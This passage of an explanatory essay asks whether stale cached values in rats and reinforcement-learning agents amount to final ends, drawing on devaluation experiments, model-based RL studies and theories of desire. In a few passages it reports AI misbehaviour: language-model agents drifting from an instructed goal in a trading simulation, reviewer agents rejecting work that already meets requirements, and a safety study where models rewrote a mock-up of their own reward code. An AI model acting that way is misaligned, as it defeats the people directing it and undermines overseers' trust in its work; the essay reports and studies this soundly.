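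Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, replaced the score with a pass or a fail. An agent passes if it comes close to the best possible return from starting points everywhere, even though it still trains only in the zone around T1. They first compared three small planners that had done equally well before the change. The only one that passed updated the values of states picked at random from the whole grid. The second updated only the value of the state it was in. Much like Okitsu and Sakai's simulated rat, it looked one step ahead and relied on stored values beyond that, and those outside the zone never changed. The third used a model that predicted two steps ahead and had the same fault as the five-step model.

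Both failing planners earned less than Sarsa(λ), which had also learned nothing useful but still walked to T1 and collected the reward of 1 there. The planners had revised only some of their values, and they mostly moved back and forth until the trial ended with no reward. Partly corrected values can therefore lead to worse results than values that are consistently out of date.

Wan and colleagues then tested PlaNet and DreamerV2, a related program, on a simulated arm that has to reach one of two targets, and both failed. Their models train on past experience stored in a *replay buffer*. After the change, the buffer still held many records of T1 giving a reward of 4, and DreamerV2's model kept overestimating the reward there. When the researchers emptied the buffer at the moment of the change, the model learned the new reward at T1 correctly but forgot the rewards everywhere else, because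 neural networks tend to forget what they are no longer trained on.

Unlike the rat that presses on a cached value, these agents did consult a prediction of the outcome, but the prediction was wrong because their old records outnumbered the new ones. They also differ from the full rats that had not yet eaten while full, because they had received the new reward many times.

*Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) repaired these failures by changing only which records the agent deletes. When a new record arrives and its neighbourhood is full, the agent deletes the oldest record from that neighbourhood and leaves distant ones alone. With this change, PlaNet, DreamerV2 and a neural-network version of DYNA all passed. With an ordinary large buffer, DreamerV2's model estimated the devalued target's reward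 at about 2.5 when it was actually 1. The other target's reward was 2, so a planner using this model would still choose the devalued one. With local forgetting, the estimate fell to about 1. On the hill-climbing task, the agent with local forgetting needed about 30,000 stored records, while the agent with the best ordinary buffer stored 4.5 million and still failed.

Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup (2024), in *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, divided the model into parts that each cover one region. The agent learns to detect unfamiliar rewards, and when one appears it clears the old records for that region and retrains only the matching part of the model. This method also let PlaNet and Dreamer adapt, so the failures of 2020 and 2022 do not show that planning with neural networks is inflexible in general. The repairs have been modest in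 scope, though. The arm in the 2023 tests needed about 25 actions to reach a target, and Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues warn that longer tasks may demand better planning as well as better memory.

An agent can also have an accurate model and act badly. *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets* (2026) describes an agent that learned several tasks in turn, with one network to predict the world and another, the actor, to choose actions. The actor lost its skill at an early task, but the prediction of reward for that task kept 99, 106 and 101 per cent of its original sharpness in three runs, although the researchers had predicted that it would fade. Overtrained rats similarly keep their knowledge of what the lever brings while they press out of habit. But no reward lost its value in this experiment, so it shows only that such an agent can keep its knowledge of a task while losing the ability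 to act on it, and not that its actor would persist after devaluation.

### What the training method leaves open

Keßler, Bautista-Salinero and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference*, simulated agents searching for rewards of 0, 25, 50 and 75 on a grid of 100 squares. Some learned alone and others could also watch an expert. After ten trials the expert left, and in one experiment two of the rewards swapped places. All the agents with a model performed worse at first and then recovered. They used a DYNA model, so they also acted on cached values.

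The plain model-free agent, a Q-learner that had learned alone, was the only one whose performance did not drop after the swap. It had explored more than the others and had often settled on one of the smaller rewards, so its performance probably had less room to fall. The performance of a model-free agent that had followed the expert's movements collapsed, but it collapsed just as badly in an experiment where the rewards stayed in place, so stale values cannot be the main reason. Keßler and colleagues suggest that this agent had seen little beyond the expert's route and had no good values to fall back on. All these agents kept receiving rewards after the swap, so the experiment tests relearning more than devaluation.

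Some agents are designed to have both habitual and goal-directed control. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-Like Agents* (Bao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated people built for three-dimensional scenes. A habitual controller matches cues in the scene to a list of habits, each with a strength between 0 and 1. A goal-directed controller uses a language model to predict the consequences of several actions and rates how well each serves the current goal. An arbiter takes a weighted sum of the two ratings, giving habit more weight when the simulated person is stressed, tired or overloaded.

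Suppose an unstressed character gives goals a weight of 0.7 and habits 0.3. A habit of strength 0.9 that now serves the goal poorly, at 0.1, scores 0.34. A new action rated 0.8 for the goal, with no habit behind it, scores 0.56 and wins. If stress cuts the weight on goals to 0.28 and raises the weight on habits to 0.72, the habit scores 0.68 and the new action 0.22. The stressed character would then carry on with an action that had lost its purpose. Bao and colleagues compiled 571 everyday habits from earlier research and had a language model choose some for each character and set their strengths. Reward played no part in this, so the habits could not be stale values. The design shows what follows if people have two controllers, but it gives no evidence that an agent develops them by learning.

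An agent with no separate planner may still respond to a change while learning is switched off if it has a memory. A language model's reply depends on its *weights*, the numbers set during training, and on its *context*, the text it is currently working from. When the model acts as an agent, the context includes a record of its actions and their results. If the record shows that an action no longer produces reward, the model can choose differently without any change to its weights. A recurrent network, which carries its internal activity from one step to the next, could in principle do the same.

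The evidence that language models use this ability to plan is mixed. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, cite an experiment in which GPT-3, an early language model, showed signs of planning in a text-based choice task. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested Centaur, a language model trained to predict people's choices in psychology experiments, on a task in which the reward switched from one option to the other partway through. Centaur moved only weakly away from the option that was no longer rewarded. In some runs it chose that option 40 to 60 per cent of the time, which may have been random switching. Both models learned mainly by predicting text, so such training evidently does not determine how a model responds to a changed reward.

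### Agents that go on with a subgoal

Language-model agents usually receive their goals as written instructions, so a researcher can remove the reason for a subgoal without changing any reward. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, did this with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Each model managed a simulated investment fund. Its main goal was to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in the fund, but the instructions told it to maximise returns first, until the firm had $5 billion in assets, enough to make large environmental investments. The agent then had to immediately put its whole budget into low-emission stocks and sell the high emitters. Nobody told it when the firm reached the threshold, so it had to look up the figure.

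The researchers set the profit phase to a fixed length of up to 64 simulated quarters and scored the next ten quarters. They used two scores from 0 to 1 to measure *goal drift*, their term for departure from the main goal. One score covered buying the wrong stocks, and the other covered failing to sell them.

All four models drifted more after longer profit phases. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases showed no drift in any of 240 runs. Even after 64 quarters (more than 90,000 tokens of text), it only occasionally kept stocks it should have sold. Claude 3.5 Haiku bought almost entirely the right stocks but kept more of the old ones after longer profit phases. Across the models, failing to sell was a larger problem than buying the wrong stocks.

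Arike and colleagues tested whether the models had lost track of instructions far back in the text. When they replaced the profit phase with a single token repeated to the same length, most of the drift disappeared. They then kept the messages to the agent but replaced all its replies with a meaningless sentence. The more of these replies the context held, the more the agents kept producing nonsense when they should have been trading. This suggests that the agents were copying their own earlier behaviour, although most of the correlations behind this conclusion were not statistically significant. If so, the drift is more like a habit that grows with repetition than a cached value, because the meaningless replies had never earned anything.

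In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the task with models released in 2025, making profit the main goal and low emissions the temporary one. The newer models consistently recognised when the temporary phase had ended. Most then drifted little, although Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B had more trouble. The researchers also had the weaker GPT-4o mini run the 32-quarter temporary phase and ten quarters after it, then gave its full record to a newer model. Only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift within ten quarters. The others mostly put new money into profitable stocks but did not sell the low-emission stocks they had inherited.

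The models may have failed partly because they misread the task. In another test, GPT-5-mini kept to its goal consistently only when the instructions said explicitly that the budget included stocks it already held. An agent that applies the instruction only to new money has no reason to sell existing stocks. But the instructions in the handover test did make this explicit, and the same models recovered completely in other settings.

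In a further test, without any handover, each model pursued profit for 15 quarters before the researchers edited the original instructions to call for low emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasons at length before answering usually switched. This is a small parallel to the human experiments, in which people with more time to prepare were less likely to give an old response. These results are for 2025 models, and they varied so much between model families that they are a poor guide to later models.

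Goal drift also occurs outside the trading simulation. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents that keep searching a topic after finding what they need, and reviewer agents that reject others' work even when it already meets the task's requirements.

### How close this comes to devaluation

In the trading task, as in a devaluation test, an agent loses its reason for doing something, and researchers see whether the activity declines. As with rats, longer practice tends to make the activity persist. The method is more like feeding a rat until it is full than poisoning its food, because the fund has enough profit for its purpose, but profit itself does not become bad.

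But the models' weights stayed the same throughout the simulation, so the profit phase could not have raised a cached value for buying profitable stocks. The instructions specified the subgoal, its purpose and when to drop it. A rat has to learn for itself what the lever brings, whereas the trading agent had to notice that a threshold had passed and follow a rule it had been given. The agent could fail because it did not check the firm's assets, misread the rule, or let its earlier trades outweigh the rule, but devaluation was not designed to detect any of these failures. The closest human comparison is the Amsterdam snack experiment, where a plain instruction stopped nearly all the pressing.

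The written record can also lose the reason for a subgoal. Long-running agents often compress their context to make room. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of such agents, reports that compression can silently remove safety constraints given at the start, because they seem irrelevant to the task until the agent breaks them. A summary that kept "maximise returns" but dropped "until the firm has $5 billion" would leave the agent with a recommendation and no record of what it was for, much as a cached action value keeps no record of the outcome it was based on.

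Schulz and Scheuber propose an experiment much closer to the animal one, though they have not run it. They would use rewards to train two identical copies of a language-model agent, one briefly and one for longer, to give particular responses to particular cues. They would then make one outcome worthless, either by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase or by telling the agent, and test both copies without feedback.

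Language models have read about habits, so a model might keep responding for a devalued outcome after long training because the psychology literature describes people and rats doing so. Schulz and Scheuber would therefore describe the training history to another copy that hasn't been trained, and see whether it behaves the same way. They would also try to disable any direct link from the cue to the response inside the trained network. If overtraining had built a habit, the agent should still know which response earns which outcome, and disabling the link should make it sensitive to devaluation again. If its goal-directed control were weak instead, it should have poor knowledge of which response earns which outcome, and disabling the link should not help. This test resembles the studies that inactivated parts of overtrained rats' brains. It depends on finding a separable link, which a network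 may not have.

### Agents that no longer learn from reward

Most companies fix a language model's weights before they release it. The model then keeps whatever tendencies training left, whether or not they still serve a purpose, like the agent at the lever with its learning rate set to zero. Schulz and Scheuber describe a safety study in which researchers trained models on a series of tasks where the models could get the reward without doing the work. On rare occasions, the models later rewrote a mock-up of the code that calculated their reward. If a developer released a model with this tendency, tampering that earned no reward would not make it less likely to tamper again.

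A released model's persistence is hard to interpret because its weights are fixed. A rat that keeps pressing through a long extinction test is resisting evidence that would normally change its behaviour. In the model, such evidence never changes the weights, which hold the tendency. The model would keep a firmly established goal and a trivial quirk for equally long, so how long it keeps them cannot show whether either has become an end.

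A user's messages can still change what the model does for the rest of a conversation. Schulz and Scheuber distinguish a state in the context, which a fresh conversation removes, from a state in the weights, which returns every time. If a correction exists only in the context, the old tendency comes back in the next conversation. Some systems save notes for later conversations, which can preserve both corrections and errors. In *Continual Enterprise World Model Discovery in Dynamic Systems* (2026), agents that kept and revised one description of a changing business system generally predicted better than agents that started again after each change. But in the last of four worlds, where an old rule no longer applied, the agents with the inherited description kept predicting the rule's effects. They scored 3 to 10 points lower than agents that started again, with all three language models tested.

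An agent that can update its knowledge must still observe evidence of a change before it can adapt. *Physical Experience Builds Continual Spatial World Models* (2026) compared agents in a maze after a gate closed on their usual route. The agent with frozen knowledge kept heading for the closed gate and failed. An agent that could update recovered once the gate came into view, and it changed course sooner when it could see farther.

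*Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) proposes that a robot should restart its learning when events no longer match its model's predictions. This would help when a gate is closed or a lever stops delivering pellets. If the model predicts what will happen but not what it is worth, the robot might miss a devalued outcome, because the same pellet would still arrive as predicted.

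Otherwise developers have to make the correction by retraining the model, and earlier training can make retraining harder. Schulz and Scheuber cite experiments by Nikishin and colleagues in which agents that had relied too heavily on their earliest experiences learned the rest of their task less well than identical agents with ordinary training.

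## Whether an outdated cached value amounts to a final end

An overtrained rat, a driver heading for an old address and a program with fixed weights can all continue an action after the reason for it has gone. One can argue that each has acquired a final end. A final desire moves an agent to act without serving any further desire. The outdated cached value of pressing the lever moves the rat to press it, and serves no further desire because the rat no longer wants the sugar. By this argument, the rat has a final desire to press the lever.

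Much of the argument's appeal comes from the link between wanting and acting. Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, quotes the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's remark that "the primitive sign of wanting is trying to get". A cached value also contains no record of sugar from which the rat could derive its pressing.

But one desire can "serve" another in two ways. An agent may currently derive the first desire from the second, as a woman who cares about her health derives her desire for vegetables. Agents don't derive stale values this way. Or the agent may act because it expects something further, and a cached value of 0.9 is an expectation of reward, even if the agent has no idea what kind. Someone who pushes a button because it has always brought a reward, and who has forgotten what the reward was, is still pushing it for the reward. If the rat resembles this person, its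 stale value does serve something further and the argument fails.

Some psychologists would also deny that a learned association between a stimulus and a response supplies any motivation of its own. Eder and Dignath (2021) defend this claim, which Kurt Lewin made a century earlier, in *Associations do not energize behavior*. If they are right, hunger could still be driving the rat, as on McDougall's view of motor habits. The objection is stronger against a bare link that grows with repetition than against a cached value, because the stored numbers alone determine what the simple agent at the lever does.

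### Reflexes, tics and Radioman

A movement that serves no further desire does not necessarily express a final desire. A tap below the kneecap makes the leg kick, and the kick serves no further desire, but it doesn't express a final one either. Tics also serve no further desire. Allport counted them among his autonomous motives, but a man who would be glad to lose his tic hardly wants to twitch.

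Even when an agent acts, rather than just a leg moving by reflex, the action may not show a desire. Pober recounts an example from the philosopher Warren Quinn in which a man called Radioman turns on every radio he comes across. He gets no pleasure from it and can give no reason for it. Although he crosses rooms and works switches, most people hesitate to say that he wants the radios on. Quinn concluded that a tendency to do something is not enough for desire.

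Animals provide a case between the knee and Radioman. Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, describe a pigeon that pecks at a small visual signal because the signal has always come before food. The experimenters then cancel the food whenever the bird pecks. The signal stops predicting food, so the pecking dies out. Once the bird stops, food follows the signal again, and the pecking returns. Their record of one bird shows two cycles in 40 trials, and they say the pattern often continues indefinitely. A bird that pecked in order to get food should learn to hold back, since holding back brings food, but here that food starts it pecking again.

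A defender of the argument can point out that the habit system compares cached values, whereas a reflex involves no comparison. Shea and colleagues describe this system as choosing among the available actions by their stored values. The agent at the lever presses because pressing has a stored value of 0.9 and resting has only 0.2, and it would rest if resting had a stored value of 1. Haas, in *Reinforcement learning*, draws a similar line between habits, which change gradually with experience, and inborn responses, such as those of chickens that peck for hundreds of trials at a feeder that gives no seed. The forum post *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* uses "desire" for whatever leads an agent to do one thing rather than another when considering both. This broad definition covers outdated cached values but not reflexes.

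The reply separates cached values from reflexes, but it weakens the argument. The agent can compare pressing with resting because both numbers estimate the same thing, total future reward. That makes the stored value look like an expectation of something further, and an agent that presses because of such an expectation is not pressing for the sake of pressing. An agent that stores preferences avoids this problem, since its preferences compete without estimating anything. But its pressing is then much like Radioman's switching, a strong tendency that involves no view about what is worth having. Competition is also easy to produce, since an engineer could build a machine with several twitches that always performs the strongest.

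So the short argument needs a fuller account of final ends. Philosophers and psychologists have proposed several distinguishing features of such ends, and an outdated cached value has only some of them.

### Outlasting a purpose

If something is wanted for its own sake, the wanting should persist after the thing stops being useful for anything else, as the mother in Allport's example goes on loving her son whatever he does. An outdated cached value meets this condition for a while. The overtrained rat keeps pressing after it has stopped wanting sugar, and the agent at the lever presses fifteen times for no gain before it rests.

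Many things last without anyone wanting them, though. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin, 2022) mentions a leak in a gas hose that persists because the gas poisons anyone who comes to repair it, but the leak is not there for the sake of anything. Some outdated values survive in much the same way, as when the cached agent stopped pressing before experience had fully corrected its value. The pigeon's pecking also lasts without any sign that the bird wants to peck. An agent that persists may also simply still want the original reward, as Vázquez-Millán and colleagues argue about people.

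An agent's behavior is more informative once it has had plenty of experience of the change. If it wants the lever down, every press gives it what it wants, so the absence of food is no reason to stop. If it is acting on a cached value, every press brings less than it expected, and the value drops. Most rats in extinction tests do slow down, which fits a falling value. The 1983 rats that kept pressing for spoiled food, and the mice that kept pressing even though it delayed their drink, look more like agents that want to press. But repetition alone could also explain their behavior, so persistence doesn't settle the question even after plenty of experience.

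### Representing something to bring about

An end is something to be achieved, so an agent that has one presumably represents it in some way. Heyes and Dickinson (1990) defended a demanding version of this requirement. They argued that we should explain an animal's action by its beliefs and desires only with experimental evidence that a belief that the action causes some outcome and a desire for that outcome interacted rationally to produce it. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (Dolan and Dayan, 2013) defines goal-directed action by nearly the same two conditions.

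Heyes and Dickinson defended the requirement because people are too easily drawn to explanations by belief and desire, even for a sunflower that turns to the light. They argue that nobody should take such an explanation as a literal description of what goes on inside an animal unless scientists can say when it would be wrong. They do not treat one failed test as conclusive. If the rats had never drunk sugar solution while thirsty, for example, a researcher could wrongly conclude that thirsty rats had no desire for it.

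Allen and Bekoff, who criticised Heyes and Dickinson, replied that an action might fail the test and still come from an intentional state. Heyes and Dickinson ask how anyone would then tell it from an action that does not. Behaviour that suits the animal's surroundings is not enough evidence, because evolution can give an animal sensible behaviour that it does not understand. An observer can tell the two kinds of action apart only when circumstances change in a way evolution did not prepare the animal for, as in a devaluation test.

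Pressing that survives devaluation fails their test if the outcome is sugar. The short argument, however, is about a desire to press, and a rat that loved pressing would also keep pressing after the sugar was devalued, so it would fail too. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* gives the standard view that animals perform habits without the goal in memory. This matters less than it seems, because the missing goal is the food. To test for a desire to press, one would have to apply the requirement one step earlier and ask whether the rat believes that some movement lowers the lever, and wants the lever lowered.

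A cached action value falls short of a final end. It is a number attached to a movement the agent can make in a situation, and it contains nothing about what the world is like when the movement succeeds. It could still be said to represent an action, such as pressing a lever, as a thing to do. Shea and colleagues describe a restaurant where customers order by number. The number 142 on the waiter's slip is a complete instruction to cook Sichuan beef with rice. The chef can carry it out or fail to, although no part of it stands for beef or for rice. "Press", with a high cached value, could be an instruction of this sort.

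An agent with only a cached value for pressing a lever may have an instruction and no way to reason from it. A chef who reads an order written out in English can see which dishes need beef and count the portions, but an order given only as numbers does not show this. Similarly, nothing in the stored value for pressing connects it with other ways of moving the lever. In *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, Butlin takes a related view of artificial agents that store action values. He asks whether any of their internal states could be experiences that feel good or bad, and finds the action values more like feelings of motivation. They are the result of the agent's evaluation and do not feed into further thought. A cached action value may therefore be no more than an impulse to press.

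### Finding other ways

A person who wants a room dark will draw the curtains if the light switch breaks. *Agency from a causal perspective* lists this kind of adaptation as the most important feature of goal-directed agents, which do things for reasons. It is also the most practical feature to test.

Suppose the researchers bolt the agent's lever in place and hang a rope beside it that pulls the lever down. An agent that wants the lever down, and knows what the rope does, will pull the rope. The agent with cached values has no stored value for pulling the rope. It pushes the bolted lever until the value of pushing falls below 0.2, and then it rests. If it happens to try the rope, the lever goes down, no food comes, and the rope's value stays at zero. If the rope had delivered good food, the agent would have learned to pull it. So the agent learns new means by trial and error, but only means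 to reward.

An agent with a cached value for a situation, such as hearing a tone, looks for new ways to bring that situation about, at least until the value fades. If an outdated value ever amounts to a final end, conditioned reinforcers are more likely to provide an example than overtrained lever presses.

### Estimates and desires

When the food turns bad, a cached value of 0.9 becomes a wrong estimate. If Alice likes vegetables for their own sake and then learns that they do nothing for her health, her liking does not become wrong, because it was never an estimate of anything. This seems the clearest difference between an outdated cached value and a final end, although philosophers disagree about whether a desire can be an estimate.

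The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides theories of desire by whether they treat action, pleasure, or the way desires open us to reward-based learning as essential to desire. Timothy Schroeder defends a theory of the last kind. His book *Three Faces of Desire* rejects the view that a desire is whatever motivates action. One reason, according to the review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, is that intentions and habits also motivate action. He would therefore reject the first step of the short argument, because its definition of a final desire does not distinguish desires from habits.

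On Schroeder's theory, an intrinsic desire (philosophers' usual term for a final desire) depends on what the agent's reward system treats as a reward, meaning whatever triggers a certain kind of learning. Pober repeats an example from Schroeder's later work with Nomy Arpaly. Juan, a novice dancer, steps back as his more experienced partner approaches, and the partner smiles. If the smile makes Juan's brain produce a positive learning signal, it was a reward for him, presumably because he has an intrinsic desire for something it signifies, such as approval.

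The agent at the lever got its reward only from eating, so on this theory it did not want pressing for its own sake even when the food was good. Spoiling the food cannot have added a reward for pressing. The stored value of 0.9 belongs to the part of the system that predicts reward, and Arpaly and Schroeder deny that predictions are desires, because predictions, unlike desires, are true or false. They argue similarly that addictive behaviour comes from a bad prediction and not from an intrinsic desire, because addicts' brains consistently predict more reward from the drug than it brings. This can reduce the addict's blame for the behaviour.

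Their theory still allows a means to become an end. According to the reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, a representation counts as an intrinsic desire if it can keep producing reward signals independently of its association with anything else. A tone would qualify if it stayed rewarding after animals had learned that no food would follow. So would the middle state in the world that Marklund and colleagues imagined, where the designer mistakenly gives the agent a reward of 5 for being there. The agent would then have a final end because of the designer's mistake. A stale value lacks this independence, because it falls as the agent finds that food no longer follows.

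The reviewer doubts another of Schroeder's conclusions, that we desire food as a means to keeping blood sugar and other quantities at their proper levels. Schroeder concludes this because hunger comes and goes, while he takes intrinsic desires to be stable. On this view, a hungry child who reaches for a roll does not want it for its own sake. Anyone who finds that hard to believe may have less trust in what the theory implies about the lever.

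Pober thinks that Schroeder and Arpaly tie desire to the wrong part of the reward system. In his example, Homer loved a chocolate bar as a child. Years later he sees one, his mouth waters, he buys it, and he finds it far too sweet. Since the bar brings no reward, their theory implies that Homer did not want it, though he may have wanted the taste he remembered. Pober finds it obvious that Homer wanted the bar. He also argues that a desire has to move the agent before the agent gets the thing, but the brain registers a received reward only afterwards. The signal that comes early enough to cause the action is the expectation of reward, so Pober identifies a desire for something with the reward system's expectation that it will be rewarding.

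Pober's theory allows desires to be mistaken, so being an estimate no longer counts against the stale value. But the theory does not make pressing the lever the object of the rat's desire. Pober discusses an experiment in which monkeys earned apple juice by pressing a lever when a light blinked. Their dopamine neurons responded to the juice early in training, and later to the light instead. He takes the light to be a sign of juice, and the desire to be a desire for juice. By the same reasoning, the rat's lever would be a sign of sugar, and the rat, like Homer, would be drawn to something it is going to dislike. But Pober requires a real association in the brain between the sign and what it signifies. A cached value has no link to sugar in particular, so it is unclear what the rat would want.

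Haas has a more permissive theory, on which to desire something is to attach reward or expected value to it, without necessarily being aware of doing so. A person can desire both to drink coffee, which is rewarding, and to grind the beans, which has only expected value. The desire to grind is instrumental. A stale value easily qualifies as a desire on this theory. It is a desire to press, of the same kind as the desire to grind beans in someone who no longer likes coffee.

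These three theories disagree about whether a stale value is a desire, but none of them implies that it is a final one. This is a considerable weakness in the short argument, which assumes that a desire with no surviving purpose must be final, when it could be an instrumental desire that has outlasted its purpose.

Some habits, however, grow only by repetition and do not estimate reward, so they are not mistaken when reward changes. Final ends share this property, but so does the knee-jerk reflex, so it does not show that these habits are final ends.

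### Standing by it

People can think about what they want, and sometimes they disown it. Those who act on a stale value will usually give it up when they notice what they are doing, like the driver who turns round when she notices that she is heading for her old house. They will not feel that they have sacrificed anything, whereas a music lover who gave up music because of the cost would feel a loss.

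This makes reflection useful evidence in human cases, but a final end does not seem to require it. Babies and rats presumably want some things for their own sake, and neither examines its aims. Adults also have final desires that they would rather not have. The forum post on desires includes ones a person does not endorse, such as "I can't resist another cigarette". Allport describes a businessman, long since rich, who works himself into ill health and sometimes back into poverty to carry out his plans. He might regret his life on reflection and still want those plans to succeed for their own sake.

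Reflecting on a motive may also change it. A miser who began hoarding as a sensible precaution and continued because of an outdated cached value might decide, when his daughter asks about it, that he admires thrift. If he now saves for the sake of thrift, he has a new end, which depends more on his judgement than on the cached value. But he could also have invented this reason on the spot to avoid looking foolish, so his answer is weak evidence of what moved him before she asked.

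### Four agents at one lever

The marks of a final end are easier to compare in agents whose workings we know, such as four hypothetical ones. The first is a reflex machine whose arm drops onto a lever whenever the lever is in front of it. The second and third have cached values of 0.9 for pressing the lever and 0.2 for resting, but the second is still learning and the third has its learning switched off. The fourth is a planner that receives a reward of 0.9 each time the lever goes down, whatever follows, and 0.2 for resting. The food that the lever delivers then turns bad, and any agent can leave it uneaten without penalty.

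| Mark of a final end | Reflex machine | Cached values, still learning | Cached values, learning off | Planner that values pressing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carries on once the food is bad | Yes | For a while | Yes | Yes |
| Represents something to bring about | No | At most a bare instruction | At most a bare instruction | Yes, the lever being down |
| Finds new ways to bring it about | No | No, only new ways to reward | No | Yes |
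| Holds no estimate that the bad food makes false | Yes | No | Disputed | Yes |
| Stands by it on reflection | No | No | No | Only if it can also examine its aims |

The reflex machine carries on indefinitely and is never mistaken, which the learning agent cannot match. Persistence and freedom from error therefore cannot be enough for a final end, even together. The planner differs because it represents its goal and can find other ways to reach it.

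In the familiar box, the frozen agent and the planner both keep pressing the lever, and researchers cannot distinguish them with a devaluation test. The two behave differently when the researchers bolt the lever and provide the rope. If the planner knows what each action will do, it compares 0 for pushing the bolted lever with 0.9 for pulling the rope, and pulls the rope. The frozen agent pushes the bolted lever. They may also behave differently if the researchers start them in an unfamiliar corner, where the planner can work out a path but the frozen agent has nothing useful stored.

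The agent with cached values could also take the new routes if its training had covered them, so new routes are not the whole difference between it and the planner. If it had also earned good food during training by pulling the rope and by setting out from every corner, it would have stored high values for all of these and would use them after freezing. The forum post *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* compares two players of noughts and crosses, one that works out its best move from the rules and one that looks it up in a table. They play the same games, although the first seems more goal-driven. If the planner's knowledge is also fixed, someone could copy its choice in every possible situation into a table, and no new route within those situations would distinguish the planner from the table.

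The remaining difference is in how the choices depend on one another. All the planner's choices about the lever depend on one number, the 0.9 it receives when the lever goes down. Changing that number to zero stops the planner from pressing the lever, pulling the rope and crossing the box. In the table, each of these choices has its own entry, and someone would have to change the entries one by one. Response to new routes is a good test of this difference because an agent whose choices depend on one number can usually apply that number to cases it has not met.

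This suggests a devaluation test for pressing itself. Researchers could make the lever's going down unpleasant for a rat while the rat is not the one lowering it, then see whether the rat does less of everything that lowers it. A rat that wanted the lever down should give up both the lever and the rope, while a rat with a cached value for pressing should keep pressing, as it did when the sugar was spoiled. A final end would thus be more flexible than a habit in one respect, because an agent that stopped caring about the end would immediately drop every means to it.

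Some writers would not call the frozen agent an agent. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) holds that the essential property of agency is the ability to model what one's actions would bring about. A system that only looks up stored values lacks that ability, whether or not it is still learning. Butlin draws the boundary elsewhere, for a reason that bears on whether the frozen agent is making a mistake.

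### When nothing corrects the value

While an agent is learning, it adjusts its stored values according to what happens when it acts. Suppose someone secretly doubled both of its values while the food was still good, to 1.8 for pressing and 0.4 for resting. The next press would produce an error of −0.9, and further presses would bring the value of pressing back down to 0.9, so the agent itself treats 1.8 as too high.

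The same change would not alter the frozen agent's behaviour. It chooses the action with the highest number, so it would press with 1.8 and 0.4, or with 7 and 3, just as it did with 0.9 and 0.2. Only the order of the numbers now affects what it does. Someone who examined how it works today without knowing its past would take the 0.9 for a preference and have no reason to read it as a forecast of reward.

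Butlin argues that a system's learning history helps determine whether it has goals. He starts from a common theory of biological function, on which the heart is for pumping blood because hearts were selected for pumping blood. This is why a heart that fails to pump is malfunctioning, while a glacier, which has no function, cannot malfunction. Learning from feedback can also set standards, because it preserves some features of a system for their effects. An image classifier such as AlexNet therefore has the function of labelling pictures, but Butlin denies that it has a goal. Its answers during training made no difference to which picture came next, so it could not learn to do one thing for the sake of a later one. A reinforcement learner can, because it keeps an action for what the action contributes to reward over a whole episode. Butlin thinks this is enough to give the system as a whole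 the goal of greater reward, by which its actions succeed or fail.

Butlin applies this to systems whose designers stop their learning after training. He prefers to say that such a system still acts, because its outputs result from a learning process that was sensitive to their consequences, though one could say that it is no longer an agent because it can no longer learn. On his view, the frozen agent's pressing is a failure by the standard set during its training, however long it continues. Butlin says that his account does not describe having a goal in mind, or what separates goal-directed from habitual behaviour in animals. It gives the frozen agent a goal only in the sense in which a habit can serve one.

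A designer could use supervised learning to train a second system only to imitate the frozen agent, and Butlin denies that this imitator would be an agent. When the food turns bad, both systems press, perhaps with the same stored numbers. Oddly, on his view only the original is failing, because it isn't getting reward, while the imitator is doing exactly what its training shaped it to do. Butlin accepts a similar conclusion about a perfect replica of a person formed by chance in a swamp, which he thinks would not immediately be an agent.

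Allport would probably have objected to judging an agent by its origins. He wrote that "motivation is always contemporary". On his view, the trained agent and its imitator should have the same motives because they work in the same way.

The two views answer different questions, so they conflict less than they appear to. The number's history can explain why 0.9 was a forecast and why it counts as a bad one. The agent's current workings determine what the number does now, which in the frozen agent is to rank one movement above another. But losing its role as a forecast does not turn the number into a final end. It still doesn't represent a result to be achieved or lead the agent to find new ways to achieve one, so the agent is now more like Radioman than like the planner that wants the lever down.

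An agent can also be mistaken by standards it currently holds, whatever its history. An overtrained rat that still knows what the lever brings, but no longer wants it, acts against its own preference when it presses. A cached agent's values for pressing and eating can also conflict, but only under the rule that connects them, and nothing applies that rule once learning stops. If the food changes after learning stops, the agent still values pressing at 0.9 and eating at 1, and these values don't conflict. The only mismatch is between its values and the food. Whether that is a mistake for the agent, or only a disappointment to whoever built it, depends on whether training gave it a goal that remains after it can no longer learn.
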